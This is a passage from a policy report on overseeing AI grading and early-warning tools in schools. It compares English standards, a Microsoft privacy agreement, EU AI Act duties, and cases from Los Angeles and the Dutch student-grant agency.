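Under England's standards, set out in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), suppliers should assess risks, test new versions before release, support their claims with evidence and run a complaints process. They must also take responsibility for standards that only a company further up the supply chain can meet, which closes one of the gaps in responsibility between model and product.

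The standards set no penalty of their own, and suppliers can declare that their own products comply. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded curriculum body, did so for its lesson-planning tools in Urquhart's post *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*. The declaration may well be right, but a school has to take it on trust. The standard on recording prompts and responses is for products that learners use, so it may not apply to a marking tool that only teachers see.

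The third is a contract, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026. The academy is a training body that the American Federation of Teachers, a union, created with $23 million from a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). Microsoft therefore helps fund the body that polices its compliance with the standard. Districts can add the standard's terms to existing contracts without renegotiation, according to K-12 Dive.

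| | Proposed state rules | English standards | Microsoft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody until a state adopts them | Nobody directly, though other laws overlap | Microsoft, towards the academy and districts that opt in |
| Fairness | Impact assessment for high-risk systems | Testing with diverse users | Regular tests; known gaps disclosed with a plan to fix them |
| New versions | Continuing monitoring | Safety test before release | Notice and control over material changes |
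| Faults | Incident response | Complaints process | Notice of data breaches within 72 hours |
| Sanction | For the state to set | None of their own | Contract remedies, including termination and damages |

For a district that adopts it, the Microsoft agreement is the strongest of the three, especially on privacy. It bans the use of student data to train models, with a narrow safety exception, even after the contract ends. It offers much less protection against wrong decisions. It covers only generative AI designed mainly for education, which excludes general chatbots and conventional models that predict dropout. The academy will instruct educators not to use AI for grading without human review, but Microsoft promises only that its products will allow for such review. The 72-hour notice requirement applies to data breaches, so 400 wrong marks would not trigger it.

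Enforcement is also slower than the publicity suggests. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* summarises the terms as requiring providers to fix violations, "or AI use is paused or ended". Under the full text, a company has a reasonable time to fix a fault, and the academy cannot expel it merely because it has not finished a repair it is pursuing diligently. A court can still act sooner against continuing serious harm. Microsoft can also leave the agreement with 60 days' notice.

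The agreement includes an unusually independent study of fairness. Microsoft must pay for it but cannot choose the researchers, direct them or delay publication. However, the agreement does not authorise the use of customers' student data, so the researchers will have to rely on sources such as public datasets, authorised studies and aggregate findings. They may therefore be unable to tell a particular district how a product treats its students.

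Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that, by 2 December, about two dozen districts had expressed interest and Anthropic had adopted the standard. A New York parent who campaigns against AI in classrooms called it "a giant nothingburger". That is too harsh on the privacy terms but fair about learning, which the agreement hardly covers.

Companies must obey a statute whether or not districts opt in. According to *Tech companies are selling kids’ data* (Echelman, 2026), California's Assembly Bill 1159, which takes effect next year, will bar technology companies from training AI on student data and extend existing protections to college students. It also sets stricter rules for how companies gather and sell student data, so it overlaps with several of the agreement's principles.

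### Los Angeles: the supplier that collapsed

In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot that was supposed to give families personal advice based on student records. AllHere, a small company, supplied it under a contract worth up to $6 million. The district had paid about half of that when AllHere put most of its staff on leave in June, and the chatbot went offline.

A former AllHere engineer then alleged that the chatbot had put students' personal information into prompts that did not need it and had sent data to servers abroad, against district policy. The Federation of American Scientists treats the misuse of data as established, although the public evidence relies heavily on this whistleblower's account. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that the company had claimed revenue of about $3.7 million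 for 2020 when it had earned about $11,000.

The Los Angeles school district is the second-largest in the United States, so a lack of staff or bargaining power does not fully explain what happened. Audited accounts might have revealed the supplier's weak finances, and a test of the data flows before launch could have settled the privacy question. The district also needed a plan in case the supplier closed, because a right to sue a bankrupt company is worth little.

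A contract for a grading or early-warning system should therefore include at least these terms:

- The supplier states in writing that it intends the product for the district's actual use.
- The district tests the product on its own past records and pays most of the price only if it passes.
- The supplier gives 60 days' notice of a new model and keeps the old version available until the district has tested the new one.
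- The supplier reports wrong results as well as data breaches, and tells every client that the same fault may affect.
- The district can export its logs and publish the error rates.
- The district can suspend the product at once and stops paying while it is off.
- If the supplier fails, it or its administrator returns and deletes the data, and the district has a manual process ready.

Districts cannot always obtain such terms. Keierleber reports that when some districts tried to opt out of Google's AI features, the company said they would lose access to its search engine. In early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked regulators to investigate.

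### Logs, incidents and the power to suspend

Once a high-risk system is running, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the school to follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure any data the school controls is relevant and representative. The school must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

Six months is often too short a time to keep records. A district may not learn whether a student flagged at 14 graduates until the student is 18, and it cannot calculate precision if it no longer knows whom it flagged. The Microsoft agreement likewise requires access logs to be kept for only 180 days, and the academy intends to delete prompts and outputs after each session by default. Deletion protects privacy, but it can also destroy the evidence a student needs for an appeal. A district can keep the score, the inputs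 and the version number until the outcome is known and the time for appeals has passed, and delete the rest.

If a school has reason to think that normal use of the system endangers students' rights, it must tell the supplier and the authority and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory grading can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. The developer then generally has up to 15 days to report the incident to the authority.

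Suspending an AI system works only if the school or exam board can manage without it. An exam board that has let its examiners go cannot switch off its automated grader during exam season, even if the law requires it. The board should keep enough examiners under contract to mark the most important papers, and count their fees as part of the cost of automation.

### A year of monitoring

This schedule is for the graduation scorecard. A district could choose other numbers, as long as it chooses them before the year begins.

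| When | Check | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Rerun last year's records | Any score differs from the log | Release no flags until someone explains it |
| Monthly | Share flagged and missing data | Flags outside 8–12% of students, or 5% of a school's attendance records missing | Hold the affected flags and correct the data |
| Before any update | Run 500 stored cases through both versions | More than 10 flags change | Keep the old version until a full test |
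| October | Compare students with the test cohort | A new school joins, or a main group's share shifts by 5 points | Test again on the most similar past students |
| January | Complaints and planted errors | Reviewers catch under 60% of planted errors | Give reviewers more time or training |
| July | Precision, recall and errors by group | Precision falls from 45% to 35%, or a group gap exceeds the limit | Issue no new flags until the district finds the cause |
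| Any time | Reports of wrong results | One fault affects 10 students | Suspend, notify and recalculate |

About a quarter of the 1,000 flagged students are due to graduate each summer, so the July check covers about 250 outcomes. If 35% of those flags were right, the rough 95% range is 29% to 41%, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the fall from 45%. A district a tenth of the size would have 25 outcomes and a range of 16% to 54%, so it could not rule out chance without combining several years of results or pooling them with neighbouring districts.

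Precision can also fall because support is working. If support enables one in ten correctly flagged students to graduate on time, their flags will count as errors in July, and precision will drop from 45% to 40.5% even though the scorecard is as good as before. For support alone to lower precision to 35%, it would have to enable 22% of those students to graduate on time. That would be a remarkable success, so the district should look for other causes first.

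One possibility is that fewer students are at risk. If the share of students who would miss graduation drops from 10% to 6.8%, precision falls to 35% even with the same recall and false-positive rate. In that case, the district might raise the threshold. Another possibility is a fault in the data, such as a new attendance code that counts school trips as absences. The monthly check should catch such a fault long before July.

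The exam body can test an essay grader faster by keeping 200 essays with agreed marks, never showing them to the supplier, and running them through every new version. If the change in marks typically varies by 0.8 points from essay to essay, the average change is accurate to within about 0.11 points. An average shift of 0.2 points would be detectable, and the exam body could hold back the update before any student received a mark from it.

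### Dutch student grants: a simple profile nobody tested

For about a decade, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk profile to find students who claimed the larger grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The profile gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. Staff used the scores to help choose whom to investigate, and inspectors visited the addresses. Students who lost their case had to repay grant money and often pay a fine.

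Anyone at DUO could have understood the profile, and it did not mention ethnicity. But students with a migration background more often took vocational courses and lived near their parents, so they came under suspicion more often. In June 2023, journalists reported that nearly all the students in the court cases they had traced had a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile. After an outside investigation, the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, or roughly €6,000 each. They presumably include some who had broken the rules, because the government concluded it could not rely on evidence gathered this way.

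The checks could easily seem to confirm the profile. Suppose two groups of 10,000 students each have a fraud rate of 2%, and the agency investigates 6% of one group and 2% of the other. It will find 12 cases in the first and 4 in the second, so the first group will appear in its records to cheat three times as often. Investigating a random sample as well would show that the rates are equal.

DUO did not record students' ethnicity, but it could still have tested its profile for ethnic bias. The national statistics office later supplied grouped figures on students' origins without identifying anyone. A similar comparison in the first year would have cost a small fraction of €61 million. The AI Act might not cover a hand-written profile like this even now, so a ministry's own rule on impact assessment should cover it.

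### Penalties

The AI Act's largest fines are for banned practices such as inferring students' emotions. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* gives the maximum as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.

Smaller companies face whichever amount is lower. The maximum fine for a high-risk breach is €120,000 for a supplier with a turnover of €4 million and €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. The smaller fine may be enough to worry a small company without putting it out of business.

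Public schools may face no fine, since each country decides whether and how much to fine its public authorities. The list of duties that carry the €15 million fine also appears to leave out Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an impact assessment depends on national law. Fines go to the state, so a fine would not have repaid the Dutch students, who got their money back because the government reversed its decisions. An authority's most useful power may be to order a school to recalculate every result that a faulty system produced.

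### Small districts, small suppliers and shared review

Few districts can do all this alone. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many lack the capacity to evaluate suppliers' claims or negotiate protective contracts. If 300 districts each spend 150 hours reviewing the same product, they spend 45,000 hours in total. A state team could instead spend 600 hours on a much better review, and each district could spend 10 hours on local checks, for a total of 3,600 hours.

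Shared review would also help small suppliers. If compliance costs €100,000 a product, that is €5,000 for each of 20 client schools but only €50 for each of 2,000, so strict rules can favour the largest companies. The European Union has simplified the paperwork for smaller companies but holds them to the same standard of protection. A district that demanded ISO 42001 certification today would exclude nearly every supplier, since even Microsoft does not expect to hold it for its educational products until the end of 2027. A single public test that every district accepts would be cheaper for suppliers and more informative for schools.

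Williamson and colleagues propose a state body that would approve every digital product before schools use it and review it periodically afterwards. Schools could use opaque technology only after showing state regulators that nothing else would achieve a valid purpose and that it improved on existing practice. This would stop many bad products, but requiring approval for every product, even spelling games, would create a long queue. It makes more sense to require approval only for systems that grade, place, admit or accuse students.

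Central review also has weaknesses. A reviewer's mistake affects every school, as happened in Wisconsin, where the state supplied the dropout predictions. A state test cannot replace local checks, because a tool's precision changes with the share of students at risk. Reviewers may also test what is easiest to document. Bellwether's *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026) notes that there are many safety frameworks for AI tools but few resources for judging whether the tools work.

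Audits can become paperwork in the same way, with auditors confirming that a bias policy exists without measuring bias. An authority can guard against this by requiring a few figures that could reveal a product's flaws, such as recall by group, and by rerunning a random selection of the tests. The best arrangement is probably for a state or national body to test the product and for the school to check its own results. The school should keep the power to stop using the product.

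### How far federal action limits US states

In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and ordered agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states with AI laws the administration considers burdensome. The pressure has had some effect, since Colorado replaced its AI law while the Justice Department was supporting a lawsuit against it.

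An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Congress does not appear to have passed a general ban on state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium. California's new student-data law shows that states are still legislating.

Purchasing rules are legally safer than general regulation. The order called for a proposal to Congress that would override many state AI laws but exempt those on child safety and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. That exemption doesn't limit the task force's lawsuits, but the Supreme Court has long let states choose what to buy much as a private customer would. A district makes that kind of choice when it refuses to pay for a grader with unknown error rates. A state's legal position would be weaker if it used its purchasing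 power to punish a company for unrelated conduct, because the Court has treated that as regulation.

A state that wants to act now can therefore start by setting conditions on what its public schools and universities buy and how they use it. Rules for private universities, or for software that families buy themselves, are more exposed to a federal challenge.
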